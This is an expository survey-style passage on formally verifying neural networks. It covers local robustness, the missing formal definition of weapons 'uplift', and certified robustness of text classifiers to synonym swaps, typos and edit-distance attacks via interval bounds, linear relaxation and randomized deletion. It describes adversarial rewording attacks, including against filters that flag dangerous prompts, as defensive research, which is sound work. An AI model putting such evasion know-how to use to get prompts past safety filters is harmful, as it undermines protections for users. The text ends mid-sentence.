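# From norm-bounded robustness to meaning-level safety: what can be formally specified

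## What a robustness certificate states and what a safety property states

Formal verification is the branch of computer science about proving that a system meets a requirement. Someone writes the requirement as a mathematical statement, called the specification, and a program called the verifier checks the system against it. Chip designers use these methods routinely, and software engineers use them to find bugs and security holes. According to *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016), a verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to check. If the verifier finds that the system violates the property, it usually produces a counterexample, which is a run of the system that shows the violation. If it finds that the system satisfies the property, some tools also produce a certificate, a proof of correctness that a separate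 program can check.

Researchers have also applied the method to neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples. Most of their proofs show that a network's answer stays the same when its input changes slightly, such as when the pixels of an image shift a little or a synonym replaces a word. People want language models, the networks that read and write text, to meet a different kind of requirement. A model should never give real help to someone who is building a weapon, however that person words the request. This requirement concerns what a text means and what a reader can do with it, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can state it precisely enough to begin a proof.

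### Local robustness

A neural network computes a function f, which takes a list of numbers and returns another. In a classifier the output list holds one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer. Let f(x) stand for that answer. Local robustness is the property that the answer is the same on every member of a chosen set of inputs around x. Write B(x) for this perturbation set. Then f is locally robust at x if

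for every x′ in B(x), f(x′) = f(x).

The usual choice of B(x) is a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed numerical distance ε of x. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, uses the example of a handwritten 7, stored as a 28 × 28 greyscale picture with 784 pixel values between 0 and 1. If distance means the largest difference at any single pixel, a ball with ε = 0.1 contains the infinitely many pictures in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.1, including some that are slightly brighter and some with a faint speckle. It excludes the same 7 with a dark drip of ink in the corner, because a few pixels change by far more than 0.1, although any person would still read a 7. When the output is a quantity rather than a label, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, require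 only that f(x′) lie within a small distance δ of f(x).

Local robustness is a weak property because it compares the network's outputs only with its own output at x. A network that classifies the 7 as a 1 throughout the ball is therefore locally robust there. One can replace f(x) with the correct label, but then a person has to supply that label. Local robustness also concerns only one x, whereas global robustness requires the same condition to hold at every x.

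A language model takes in and produces tokens, which are units from a fixed list, such as short words and pieces of long ones. It represents each token by a vector of real numbers called an embedding. The perturbation set of a sentence can therefore be a set of strings, such as the sentence with some words swapped for synonyms, or a region in the space of embeddings. Such a region also contains vectors that do not represent any sentence, a mismatch that Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap.

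A certificate of local robustness is a proof that the formula holds for a given network and a given x. In randomized smoothing, it is instead a statistical bound with a stated error rate, computed from the majority answer over many randomly altered copies of the input. No verifier can run the network on infinitely many inputs, so many verifiers reason about a simpler shape that encloses the perturbation set. Albarghouthi illustrates this with a circle inside the smallest box that contains it. If every point in the box gets the same label, so does every point in the circle. Such a verifier is sound, meaning it never declares a false property true, but it can fail to prove a true one. About a fifth of the box lies outside the circle, and a change of label in one of the corners is enough to block the proof.

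Even a sound proof applies only to a model of the network. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact arithmetic on real numbers, while the deployed program rounds at every step. Cordeiro and colleagues report that researchers searched for inputs that exploit the rounding and found counterexamples to properties that a verifier had certified. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), a new version of the field's standard language for posing questions to verifiers, requires users to declare the type "real" in a query before a verifier may reason this way. Users who do so acknowledge that the result may be unsound.

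### "Never gives weapons uplift" in the same form

Local robustness is one case of a more general pattern. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, a survey from 2018, write it as

for all x and y, P(x) implies Q(x, y),

where x is the input, y the output, P a condition on inputs and Q a condition on outputs. A much-studied example is a network that steers an aircraft away from other aircraft. It scores each possible manoeuvre and takes the one with the lowest score. In one of its specifications P requires that the intruder be at least 55,947 feet away and slow while the network's own aircraft is fast, and Q requires that the score for doing nothing be below 1,500. Engineers who knew collision avoidance chose those figures. Once they had chosen them, nothing in the specification was left to interpretation.

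Now take the requirement on language models. Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that access to a model causes. A first attempt at a specification would be: for every prompt x, and every text y that the model can produce from x, y does not give uplift. This is too strict to be of use. Language models draw their tokens at random, and the function that turns scores into probabilities, the softmax, never returns exactly zero. Unless the developer cuts off unlikely tokens, a model can in principle produce any string whatever, dangerous ones included. A usable version bounds the probability:

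for every prompt x in X, Pr[U(y)] ≤ α, where y is the model's answer to x.

Here X is the set of all prompts, α is a small number, and U is the predicate "gives uplift", a condition that is true or false of each text. Spelled out, U(y) might hold when there is a person h in some population H and a task t on some list T of harmful tasks for which

p(h completes t, given y) − p(h completes t, without y) > τ.

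Several of these symbols are easy to specify. X is the set of all strings up to the model's maximum input length. The weights and the sampling rule determine the probability of each answer, though it may be hard to compute. A company or a regulator can choose α and τ. People would disagree about H and T, but a committee could draw up both.

The term p has no definition. It links the text to the world, and it depends on what h already knows, what equipment h can get, and what a search engine would have supplied anyway. The weapons thresholds that developers publish use ordinary prose to describe such an increase. In the scheme of system, environment and property, p belongs to the model of the environment. Local robustness needs no such model, because f(x′) = f(x) compares only outputs of the same network. A proof about a car's braking system does need one, and engineers can build it from the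 physics of moving bodies. A proof about uplift would need a comparable model of readers and what they can do.

### Finite inputs, undefined predicate

Whether anyone can write down the set of inputs is a separate question from whether anyone can write down the condition on outputs. The endless variety of ways to ask for something bears on the first question, which is easy to answer.

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^20, or about 9.5 × 10^93, prompts of exactly 20 tokens. For prompts of exactly 100,000 tokens, the count has 469,898 digits. Both sets are finite, and the phrase "all strings of this length over this vocabulary" defines each of them completely.

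The perturbation sets in current proofs about text are far smaller. Suppose a sentence has 20 words, each with five synonyms. If at most one word may change, there are 101 possible sentences, including the original, and if at most two may change, there are 4,851. If every word may change independently, each position has six options, which gives 6^20, or about 3.7 × 10^15, sentences. A verifier that tried a million sentences a second would need about 116 years to check them all. Albarghouthi therefore advises against running the network on every sentence and instead encloses the whole set in a region of embedding space. The size of the set makes a property hard to check but doesn't prevent us from stating it.

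Suppose someone with unlimited computing power could list every 20-token prompt with every answer the model might give and each answer's probability. They could then check local robustness mechanically, by comparing the labels within each perturbation set and reporting any that differ. To check uplift, they would have to mark the answers that satisfy U, and nobody has a rule for doing so. Even for a single prompt and a single page of laboratory advice, whether the page gives uplift remains an open question, because a specialist may learn nothing from it and a determined student may learn a great deal.

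Answers of bounded length also form a finite set, so if each text either does or does not give uplift, the texts that do form a definite subset. Verification requires a description of that subset that a verifier can compute with, and knowing that the subset exists does not provide one. The premise is also open to question, because uplift depends on readers and laboratories and may not be a property of strings at all.

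### Two senses of "semantic"

The word "semantic" adds to the confusion because it means different things in formal methods and in ordinary language. In formal methods, the semantics of a program is its behaviour. Albarghouthi defines the semantics of a neural network as the function from the values of its input nodes to the values of its output nodes. Local robustness is already a semantic property in this sense, because it depends on what the network computes and not on how its layers are arranged. Roy and colleagues also give a semantics for verifier queries, which is a rule that assigns to each query the exact mathematical problem it represents.

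In ordinary language, semantics concerns what words mean. "This movie is delightful" and "This movie is enjoyable" are different strings with nearly the same meaning. A requirement about weapons uplift is semantic in this sense. A proof about semantics in the programmer's sense can be complete and correct without addressing what words mean.

Seshia and colleagues come closer to the everyday sense in the 2018 survey, with a property they call semantic robustness. They assume a space S of high-level descriptions and a "rendering" procedure R that turns each description into a concrete input. The property requires the network to give similar outputs on the renderings of any two similar descriptions. For a camera on a car, a description would list the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in the scene and the layout of the road, and rendering would produce the image. Seshia and colleagues say that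 much work remains on characterizing such spaces. For text, S would have to be a space of meanings with a notion of closeness, and R would have to turn meanings into sentences, but neither has an agreed definition.

### What verification researchers say about their own specifications

The lack of good specifications is an old complaint within the field, and most of it predates the worry about weapons. The 2018 survey sorts the properties that researchers had proposed for neural networks into ten kinds:

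- requirements on a whole system that contains a network, such as a minimum distance between a moving car and any obstacle;
- robustness to small changes of input;
- relations between input and output, in the P and Q form above;
- invariance, for instance that a car detector should give the same answer when the car in the picture moves or grows;
- monotonicity, for instance that a higher income, all else equal, should never lose an applicant a loan;
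- fairness;
- assumptions about the distribution of inputs;
- criteria for how thoroughly a set of tests covers a network;
- requirements over time, for networks with memory;
- properties of the training algorithm.

Some of these, including global robustness, are hyperproperties, so checking them requires looking at more than one run. None of the ten is about what a text conveys. Such a requirement fits the P and Q form only if Q is left unspecified.

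Seshia and colleagues consider it very hard, if not impossible, to write a formal specification for a task in which a network imitates human perception. They recommend specifying the larger system instead. For example, a braking system has a clear requirement even though "looks like a pedestrian" does not. Albarghouthi argues more generally that nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognize a cat or translate English into Hindi correctly, which is why people train networks for such tasks. By the same reasoning, anyone who needs a trained model to recognize dangerous advice probably lacks a definition of it. One can often state some desirable properties of a system without stating everything it should do, so Albarghouthi does not conclude that verification is hopeless. He agrees with those who consider specification harder than verification, and he describes the search for properties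 as among the hardest problems in the field and the least discussed.

Cordeiro and colleagues divide existing properties into geometric ones such as local robustness, hyperproperties, and domain-specific ones such as the aircraft rules. They also identify a problem with specifying inputs. A specification ought to cover the inputs a network will meet in use, but in most cases those inputs have no precise mathematical definition, so researchers use small regions around the training examples instead. This problem doesn't arise for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can type anything and the input set X has to contain every string.

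Their account of how a proof about a network becomes a proof about a program carries over less well. It has three steps. The first is to prove a property of the network, which operates only on vectors. The second is to prove that any network with this property, combined with the conversions between real objects and vectors, solves the task acceptably. The third is to prove that any acceptable solution makes the whole program satisfy its requirement. Current verifiers carry out the first step. For weapons uplift, nobody has written the requirement that the third step needs.

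Better notation helps with part of this. Cordeiro and colleagues objected that the earlier standard language could refer to only one network at a time and took a couple of thousand lines to state the one-line definition of robustness. Roy and colleagues describe a new version in which queries have an exact meaning and can cover several networks and their hidden layers. Its assertions are still arithmetic comparisons joined by "and" and "or". One could in principle declare a language model as one network and a trained judge of harmfulness as another, feed the model's output to the judge, and ask whether any input pushes the judge's score above 0.5. That would be a proper query about the score, but the language cannot express the question of whether the score tracks uplift.

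Translating a requirement from English into a formal language is difficult even in simpler cases. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, calls specification the bottleneck for proofs about AI agents. On one benchmark, 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The evidence is thin, and the reviewers give seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty. *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026) presents a tool for catching translation errors. One model translates the formal statement back into English without seeing the original requirement, and another judges whether the two English versions mean the same thing, so the check depends on a trained model's reading of ordinary sentences.

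Researchers have taken five positions on what to do about the missing predicate. Some keep the requirement that the answer stay the same and enlarge the set of inputs that a certificate covers, from synonym swaps to character edits and whole prompts. Others let a trained judge define the property and prove statements about the judge's verdicts. A more ambitious approach states the requirement in terms of the text's effects in a mathematical model of the world. A fourth approach avoids defining harm and compares two runs of a system. In computer security, noninterference requires that changing a secret input changes nothing a public observer can see, and differential privacy limits how far one person's data can shift the distribution of outputs. The fifth position is that no set of strings captures a requirement about meaning, so a proof about strings cannot prove that such a requirement is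 met.

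## The case for certifying larger input sets: synonym swaps

One way to bring proofs closer to meaning is to keep the formula for local robustness and put more sentences into the perturbation set B(x). Researchers do this because a program that labels film reviews as positive or negative may change its answer when someone replaces "made" with "delivered" and "films" with "movies", and a long review allows too many such combinations to test. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) counted them for IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews. The median review had 10^31 permitted rewordings, and the maximum was 10^271. A proof covers all of them, whatever search method an attacker uses.

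Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, measured how much testing can overstate a classifier's robustness. They trained a classifier on the most damaging typos that an attack program could find, a common defence called adversarial training. When the same program attacked the trained classifier, the classifier was right on 74.9% of the test sentences. They then tried every combination of up to three typos, and the classifier was right on all variants of only 25.8% of the sentences. One change that the attacks had missed was "sern" for "seen".

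The other half of the position is that the certified set can be made larger. Jia and colleagues describe their work as a stepping stone towards a wider space of attacks that is harder to characterize. They say their method could in principle handle typos and want to add insertions and deletions. Huang and colleagues suggest extending theirs to text that an attacker adds before or after a sentence. Jia and colleagues consider robustness to word swaps necessary but not sufficient for understanding language.

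Neither group was writing about weapons, but their argument could be applied to a filter that flags dangerous prompts, by proving that a flagged prompt stays flagged under every rewording in B(x). The proof doesn't require a definition of danger, because it only has to show that the filter's decision doesn't change. A person still has to decide which rewordings belong in B(x).

### Building the set of rewordings

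Jia and colleagues give each word in a sentence a list of allowed substitutes, which includes the word itself. B(x) contains every sentence formed by taking one word from each list. The counts are so large because every word may change at once.

The lists come from word vectors. In many vector spaces "good" and "bad" lie close together because people use them in similar contexts, so Jia and colleagues use a space that earlier researchers had adjusted to push antonyms apart. They take the eight nearest words within a distance threshold. A language model then filters out substitutes that read badly. It scores the passage from six words before the swap to six words after it, and a substitute is allowed only if the passage's log probability falls by no more than 5, which with natural logarithms makes the passage at most about 148 times less probable. The filter applies only at test time. Training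 uses all the neighbours so that the classifier doesn't specialize to one language model.

These lists are based on an earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues, which swapped words one at a time and looked up new neighbours after each swap. Repeated swaps could take a word far from the original, and one swap could permit or forbid another. Jia and colleagues fix the lists using the original sentence and forbid swapping a word more than once, so the set of allowed sentences can be defined in one line.

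They also tried treating each word as equivalent to its neighbours, its neighbours' neighbours and so on. Of 50,000 words, 19,122 fell into a single class that contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Another 24,389 words had no neighbours at all. Enlarging the set step by step is therefore of limited use, because repeated steps soon join opposites and add nothing for nearly half the vocabulary.

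Huang and colleagues limit the number of changes instead. They take synonyms from a database of paraphrases, keep those with the same part of speech, and allow up to δ swaps per sentence. For typos, they allow each character to be replaced by one adjacent character on an American keyboard. With up to three changes, the largest set for a sentence from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of film-review sentences, contained 5,136 variants for synonym swaps and 1,436,026 for typos.

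A limit on the number of swaps calls for a different shape in embedding space. If the verifier simply drew a box around all the allowed vectors, the box would also contain sentences in which every word had changed. Huang and colleagues use a simplex, the shape that a set of corner points spans, such as a triangle or a tetrahedron. Let x₀ be the vector of the original sentence, made by joining the vectors of its words, and let p₁, …, p_M be the vectors of all sentences that differ from it by one swap. For δ = 1 the corners are x₀ and the p's. For larger δ, each p moves δ times as far from x₀:

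z_m = x₀ + δ(p_m − x₀).

The simplex contains every allowed sentence. A sentence with δ swaps at different positions has the vector x₀ + (p₁ − x₀) + … + (p_δ − x₀), which is the average of z₁, …, z_δ, and an average of corners always lies inside the simplex. The verifier therefore handles M + 1 points instead of a number that grows exponentially with δ. However, the simplex also includes points that correspond to no sentence. At the corner z₁ with δ = 3, for example, one word's vector has moved three times as far as the synonym swap would move it.

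### Interval bound propagation

Both groups use interval bound propagation, which several of Huang's co-authors had helped develop for images. The method computes a lower and an upper bound for every number in the network, working from the input to the output.

Jia and colleagues begin by building a box around the allowed substitutes for each word, using the smallest and largest values of each coordinate of their vectors. The next step is usually a linear layer, which multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds them up. To find the largest possible result, we multiply positive weights by upper bounds and negative weights by lower bounds. To find the smallest, we do the opposite. For example, if v₁ lies between 0 and 1 and v₂ between 0 and 3, then 2v₁ − v₂ lies between −3 and 2. The linear layer is followed by an activation function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.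 Functions of this kind never decrease as their input grows, so applying them to the two bounds gives the new bounds. In the example, ReLU changes the interval from −3 to 2 into the interval from 0 to 2.

At the output, the verifier computes a lower bound on the margin, which is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label. It does this by subtracting the largest upper bound among the other labels from the correct label's lower bound. If the result is above zero, no sentence in B(x) can change the answer. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice, however many sentences B(x) contains.

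Take the sentence "great film" and a classifier that gives each word a score, adds the scores and a constant called the bias, and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. Suppose that the allowed substitutes for "film" score between 0.1 and 0.2, those for "great" score between 0.5 and 0.9, and the bias is −0.3. The lowest possible total is

0.1 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.3,

so the verifier certifies the positive label for every combination. Now add "fine" to the substitutes for "great", with a score of −0.4. The lowest total becomes

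0.1 − 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.6,

and the certificate fails. The failure is genuine, because this classifier really does label "fine film" negative. Someone has to decide whether "fine film" ought to count as a rewording of "great film" (whether substitutes keep the meaning is a question for later), and the arithmetic is no help with that decision.

Networks that developers train in the ordinary way almost never pass such a check, so both groups train for it. A network learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. The interval bounds also give an upper limit on the loss over all of B(x). Jia and colleagues minimize a weighted mixture,

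(1 − κ) × (loss on the original sentence) + κ × (upper limit on the loss over B(x)),

with κ rising to 0.8 for film reviews. They also start with shrunken boxes and let them grow to full size during training. When they used full-size boxes from the start, their convolutional network lost 5 percentage points of certified accuracy. Each pass through the training data took two to four times as long as in normal training.

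### Results from 2019

These results are now dated, and the networks were small even at the time. For IMDB, Jia and colleagues used networks with hidden layers of 100 units. One averaged the word vectors, another was a convolutional network, which processes a few neighbouring words at a time, and a third was an LSTM, which processes the words in order and keeps a running memory. They also used SNLI, a task in which the model classifies a second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. The attacker could change only the second sentence. Huang and colleagues used one-layer convolutional networks on SST and on AG News, a collection of news items in four categories.

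The table gives percentages of test items. "Under attack" means that an attack program found no change that made the model wrong. In the last column, Jia and colleagues' figures are lower limits they proved with interval bounds, and Huang and colleagues obtained theirs by trying every variant.

| Task | Training | Original text | Under attack | Right on the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional (Jia and colleagues) | ordinary | 89 | 7.9 | at least 0.1 |
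| | interval | 81 | 75.0 | at least 74.2 |
| SNLI, summed word vectors (Jia and colleagues) | ordinary | 83 | 40.5 | at least 2.3 |
| | interval | 79 | 75.0 | at least 72.7 |
| SST, up to 3 words (Huang and colleagues) | ordinary | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| | interval | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 |
| SST, up to 3 characters (Huang and colleagues) | ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| | interval | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
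| AG News, up to 2 characters (Huang and colleagues) | ordinary | 89.5 | 75.4 | 65.1 |
| | interval | 87.6 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

For the networks with interval training, the last two columns differ by only a few points, so the true worst-case accuracy is known to within that margin. The proofs for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack program took more than three hours. Adding random rewordings to the training data, a defence that needs less computation, left the IMDB convolutional network with 35.2% accuracy under attack and 0.3% certified accuracy.

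Obtaining the guarantee lowered that network's accuracy on ordinary reviews by 8 points. Jia and colleagues found that the network fit even its training data poorly, with 86% accuracy, and that making it deeper or wider did not help. They suggest that better optimization or tighter bounds might.

In the IMDB experiment, a classifier could pass every check by relying only on words that have no substitutes, since those words cannot be swapped. Jia and colleagues call this a valid way to score well but a poor strategy for robustness, so they delete every word outside the 50,000 that have adjusted vectors. This may only partly solve the problem, because 24,389 of the remaining words have no neighbours to swap in.

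### Why the boxes become loose

The bound was exact in the "great film" example because each word adds its own score and can take its worst value independently of the others. Real networks lose this property in several ways.

A box does not record which coordinate values occur together. Suppose a word has two allowed vectors, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The coordinates of each vector sum to 1. The box around them also contains (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9), so a verifier that starts from the box can prove only that the sum lies between 0.2 and 1.8. The extra points correspond to no word, so this is another example of the embedding gap.

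The same thing happens at every later layer. For example, suppose a number ranges from 0.5 to 0.9, and one layer passes two copies of it to the next, which subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but interval bounds treat the copies as independent and give a range from −0.4 to 0.4.

In a linear layer, the width of an output's interval is the sum of the input widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Contributions that would cancel in a real calculation therefore add up. If the absolute weights into every unit sum to 10, input intervals of width 0.001 grow to width 1 after three layers, even if the true output hardly changes. In *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) tried interval bounds on BERT, a widely used language network, and got no usable result, which they attribute to the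 bounds growing exponentially with depth.

Interval bounds become even looser when words interact. Ordinary layers multiply uncertain numbers by fixed weights, but the attention layers in transformers, the networks behind BERT and current language models, multiply numbers computed from one word by numbers computed from another. If both words may change, both factors are uncertain. The interval method multiplies the endpoints of the two factors' ranges, takes the smallest and largest of the four products, and adds up these extremes over all coordinates, even though there may be no choice of words that produces them all at once.

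Training can offset some of the looseness. Jia and colleagues trained an LSTM on an artificial task: deciding whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, while an attacker could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. With a larger memory and longer training, the network reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences of 3 to 10 words. A long chain of computation therefore doesn't always prevent certification. In that task, though, the right answer doesn't depend on any of the words that can change. On film reviews, where it can, the LSTM's certified accuracy was 63.0%, compared with 74.2% for the convolutional network.

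### Training the word vectors to fit

The looseness begins with the first box, so one remedy is to shrink it. Jia and colleagues already put a trainable layer between the stored word vectors and the box, so that the network could rearrange substitutes to fit a box well. When they omitted this layer, or drew the box before it, certified accuracy on the development set was at most 52.2%.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained the word vectors themselves, using a loss with two parts. The first reduces the greatest distance, in each coordinate, between a word and any of its synonyms. The second pushes the word away from randomly chosen words until they are a set distance apart. Without it, chains of synonyms would pull the whole vocabulary together and the classifier could no longer tell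 words apart. When the researchers made the required distance very small, accuracy on unaltered reviews fell sharply.

Combined with interval training, the method raised certified accuracy from 76.73% to 84.78% on IMDB, from 88.72% to 93.66% on Yelp reviews, and from 69.15% to 76.95% on a version of SST. The network was again convolutional but slightly larger, with 200 hidden units. Wang and colleagues say the combination does not extend to BERT because bounds through attention layers are too loose.

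The gain comes from making the network treat listed synonyms almost alike, so it may not extend to synonyms missing from the list. Wang and colleagues tested this by training on a random part of each word's synonyms and certifying against all of them. As that part shrank, certified accuracy fell quickly with interval training alone, but much less when they trained the word vectors with their own method and the rest of the network normally. This is encouraging for anyone whose list is incomplete. However, the synonyms left out of training came from the same eight-neighbour lists as the rest, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of rewording.

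### Transformers and linear relaxation

Transformers need bounds that track where the uncertainty comes from. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first such method. It uses linear relaxation, which bounds each number in the network by linear formulas in the input instead of by two constants. In the example of the two copies, both bounds are the formula v, so v − v cancels to 0, the correct value.

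The difficulty is the product of two uncertain numbers, which is not linear. Let x lie between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y. Since x − l_x and y − l_y are never negative, neither is their product, and multiplying it out gives

xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y.

The right-hand side is linear in x and y, so it describes a plane, which lies below the surface xy. Multiplying x − l_x by u_y − y gives a plane above the surface in the same way. With these planes and similar linear bounds for the other functions, the verifier can carry bounds on the possible values through a whole attention layer.

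Shi and colleagues tested transformers of up to three layers on Yelp and SST. They perturbed inputs within a norm ball around the vector of one word, or sometimes two, rather than using a synonym list, and reported the largest radius for which the proof succeeds. For comparison, they searched the vocabulary for the nearest single word that changes the model's answer when substituted. The averages below come from ten Yelp reviews, with one word changed and distances measured in the Euclidean norm.

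| Layers | Radius proved with intervals | Radius proved with linear relaxation | Distance to nearest word that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The last column hardly changes, so by this measure the deeper models are no more fragile, but the proofs get weaker. With intervals, the radius shrinks several hundredfold or more with each added layer. Linear relaxation does far better, but its radius still falls from 48% to 7% of the distance in the last column. Shi and colleagues left out large pre-trained models such as BERT because they judged them too hard to verify tightly. They also removed part of a standard normalization step from the models they tested, which made the bounds tighter and left accuracy about the same.

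An exact answer would avoid the looseness, but finding one is computationally intractable in general, even for simple ReLU networks. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) nevertheless aims for exact results by searching for the smallest change that alters a transformer's answer. It reports only two earlier lines of work on verifying transformers, both on sentiment classification.

Among the newest work is Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. They start from the fact that the plane above is only one of two valid choices. Multiplying u_x − x by u_y − y gives another plane below the same surface:

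xy ≥ u_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·u_y.

If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the planes are 0 and x + y − 1. At x = y = 0, the first plane is exact and the second is too low by 1. At x = y = 1, the second is exact and the first is too low by 1. The best bound takes the higher plane at each point, but it is made of two flat pieces, and the number of pieces would grow exponentially through the layers. Liu and colleagues therefore use a weighted average of the planes, with weight α between 0 and 1. Every such average is a valid bound, so an optimizer can adjust α separately for each product until the lower bound on the margin rises above zero. The 2020 method corresponds to α = 0 for every product.

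Liu and colleagues tested ten models on 140 problems each. Most were transformers with one to six layers and hidden layers of 512 units, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer relative of BERT. The proved radius was slightly larger than that of the 2020 method for one-layer models, up to 3.6 times as large for six-layer models, and up to about 2.7 times as large for TinyBERT. They treat the 2020 method as the state of the art and describe the verification of transformers as still at a very early stage.

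It is hard to tell how many more sentences a larger radius covers. A ball around a word's vector covers a synonym only if the synonym's vector lies inside it, so a larger radius may not add any sentences. The experiments also let only one word change at a time, whereas work in 2019 certified convolutional networks on reviews in which every word could change. Researchers have been able to certify deeper networks partly by using smaller input sets.

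All of these models return a label. Jia and colleagues left open whether interval bounds are useful for models that produce text, such as translation systems. Certifying a chatbot's answers would mean covering many output words in turn, each depending on the ones before it. A filter returns only a label, but an attacker can add words to a prompt as well as swap them, and a box with one range per word position cannot represent an added word. Researchers who want to cover such edits mostly use randomized smoothing, which does not require tracking bounds through the network's layers.

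## The same case for character edits and whole prompts

Adding one word at the start of a sentence moves every later word along by one place, so "film was great" and "the film was great" differ at every position. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another, where the units may be characters, words or bytes. Counted in words, the distance between these two sentences is 1, which is more sensible because a reader sees only one extra word.

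To compute the distance d(S, T), start from the left. If one string is empty, the distance is the length of the other. If both begin with the same unit, drop it from both and continue. Otherwise at least one edit is necessary, and

d(S, T) = 1 + the smallest of d(S⁻, T), d(S, T⁻) and d(S⁻, T⁻),

where S⁻ is S without its first unit. The three options correspond to deleting a unit from S, inserting one and substituting one. The perturbation set B(x) now contains every string within distance k of x.

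The fixed-length boxes of interval bound propagation cannot cover this set, and they are too loose even for substitutions. If any character may appear at any position, every range has to cover the whole alphabet, so the box contains every string of that length. Trying the variants one by one is practical only for a single edit. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) counts up to 33,742 one-edit variants of a sentence in SST-2, the two-label version of SST, and up to 85,686 for an item in AG News. The keyboard typos that researchers certified in 2019 gave at most 206 variants in SST-2 and 722 in AG News.

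### Bounding the effect of one edit

Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoid listing variants. They compute a number G such that a single edit can change the classifier's margin by at most G. If g(S) is the margin of the winning label over another label on the text S, then for every other text S′

|g(S) − g(S′)| ≤ G × d(S, S′).

A function with such a bound is called Lipschitz, and G is its Lipschitz constant. The label stays the same as long as the number of edits is less than g(S)/G. With a margin of 7 and G = 3, for example, two edits leave a margin of at least 1. Once G is known, a single run of the network is enough to certify an input.

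G is the product of one constant per layer. Inside the network the text is a sequence of vectors, so the researchers extend edit distance to such sequences: inserting or deleting a vector adds its length to the distance, and replacing it adds the length of the difference. The embedding layer's constant is the larger of the length of the longest embedding and the greatest distance between two embeddings. In a convolutional layer that reads q neighbouring positions, each vector affects q outputs, so the constant is the sum of the sizes of q weight matrices.

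For networks with ordinary training on SST-2, G ranged from 129 to 2,850, depending on how vector length was measured, and the method certified nothing. The researchers therefore divided each layer's output by its constant during training, which kept G at 1 or below. They also tried penalizing large values of G. With a strong penalty, one network was provably right on 55.7% of the validation sentences. A classifier that gives every sentence the same label gets the same score, and it is useless despite being perfectly robust.

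The table gives percentages of test items. For each task, it uses the measure of vector length that certified the most items at one edit. The Fake-News figures come from only 50 articles.

| Task | Right on original text | Right on every one-edit variant (all tried) | Proved for 1 edit | Proved for 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.80 | 62.07 | 38.80 | 13.93 |
| SST-2 | 69.69 | 45.22 | 18.69 | 1.83 |
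| Fake-News | 98.00 | 92.00 | 91.33 | 75.33 |
| IMDB | 74.57 | 67.43 | 31.37 | 5.90 |

A proof for an AG News item took about a hundredth of a second, compared with 29 seconds to try every variant. But on SST-2, keeping G at 1 lowered validation accuracy from 87.2% to 66.6% under one measure of length. The networks also had only one convolutional layer. Transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant in general, and their tokenizers merge characters into larger units before the network processes them. Abad Rocamora and colleagues leave both problems open. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) presents their method in its section on language models.

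The method proves that a label stays the same after any one or two character edits. Whether the label should stay the same depends on the text's meaning, which a single substitution can change by turning "now" into "not". Shorter texts were harder to certify. The AG News items that passed averaged 259 characters, and those that failed averaged 228. The researchers suggest this is because changing one character affects the meaning of a longer text less.

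### Deleting words at random

Randomized smoothing also works for transformers. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) makes the random copies by deleting each unit of the input independently with probability p. Let μ be the probability that the classifier assigns the majority label to a random copy.

Suppose an attacker substitutes r words. Apply the same random deletions to the original and the altered text. With probability p^r, all r substituted words disappear, the two copies are identical, and they get the same label. In all other cases, assume the worst, that the altered copy gets a different label. The score then falls by at most 1 − p^r, so

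score on the altered text ≥ μ − 1 + p^r.

If the attacker inserts r words, all of them disappear with probability p^r, and the remaining text then has the same distribution as a thinned copy of the original. The new score is at least p^r × μ, which is never lower than the bound above. If the attacker deletes r words, the thinned copies of the original that have also lost those words give a bound of (μ − 1 + p^r)/p^r, which is again no lower as long as the first bound is positive. Huang, Marchant and colleagues use the longest sequence of units that the two texts have in common to prove that the first bound also holds for any mixture of r edits, so random deletion protects against all three kinds of edit. The argument limits how far a distribution of outputs can shift when a few parts of the input change, which links it to differential privacy.

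Take a deletion rate of 0.9 and a score of 0.95. The label is safe while its score stays above one half. After five edits the bound is

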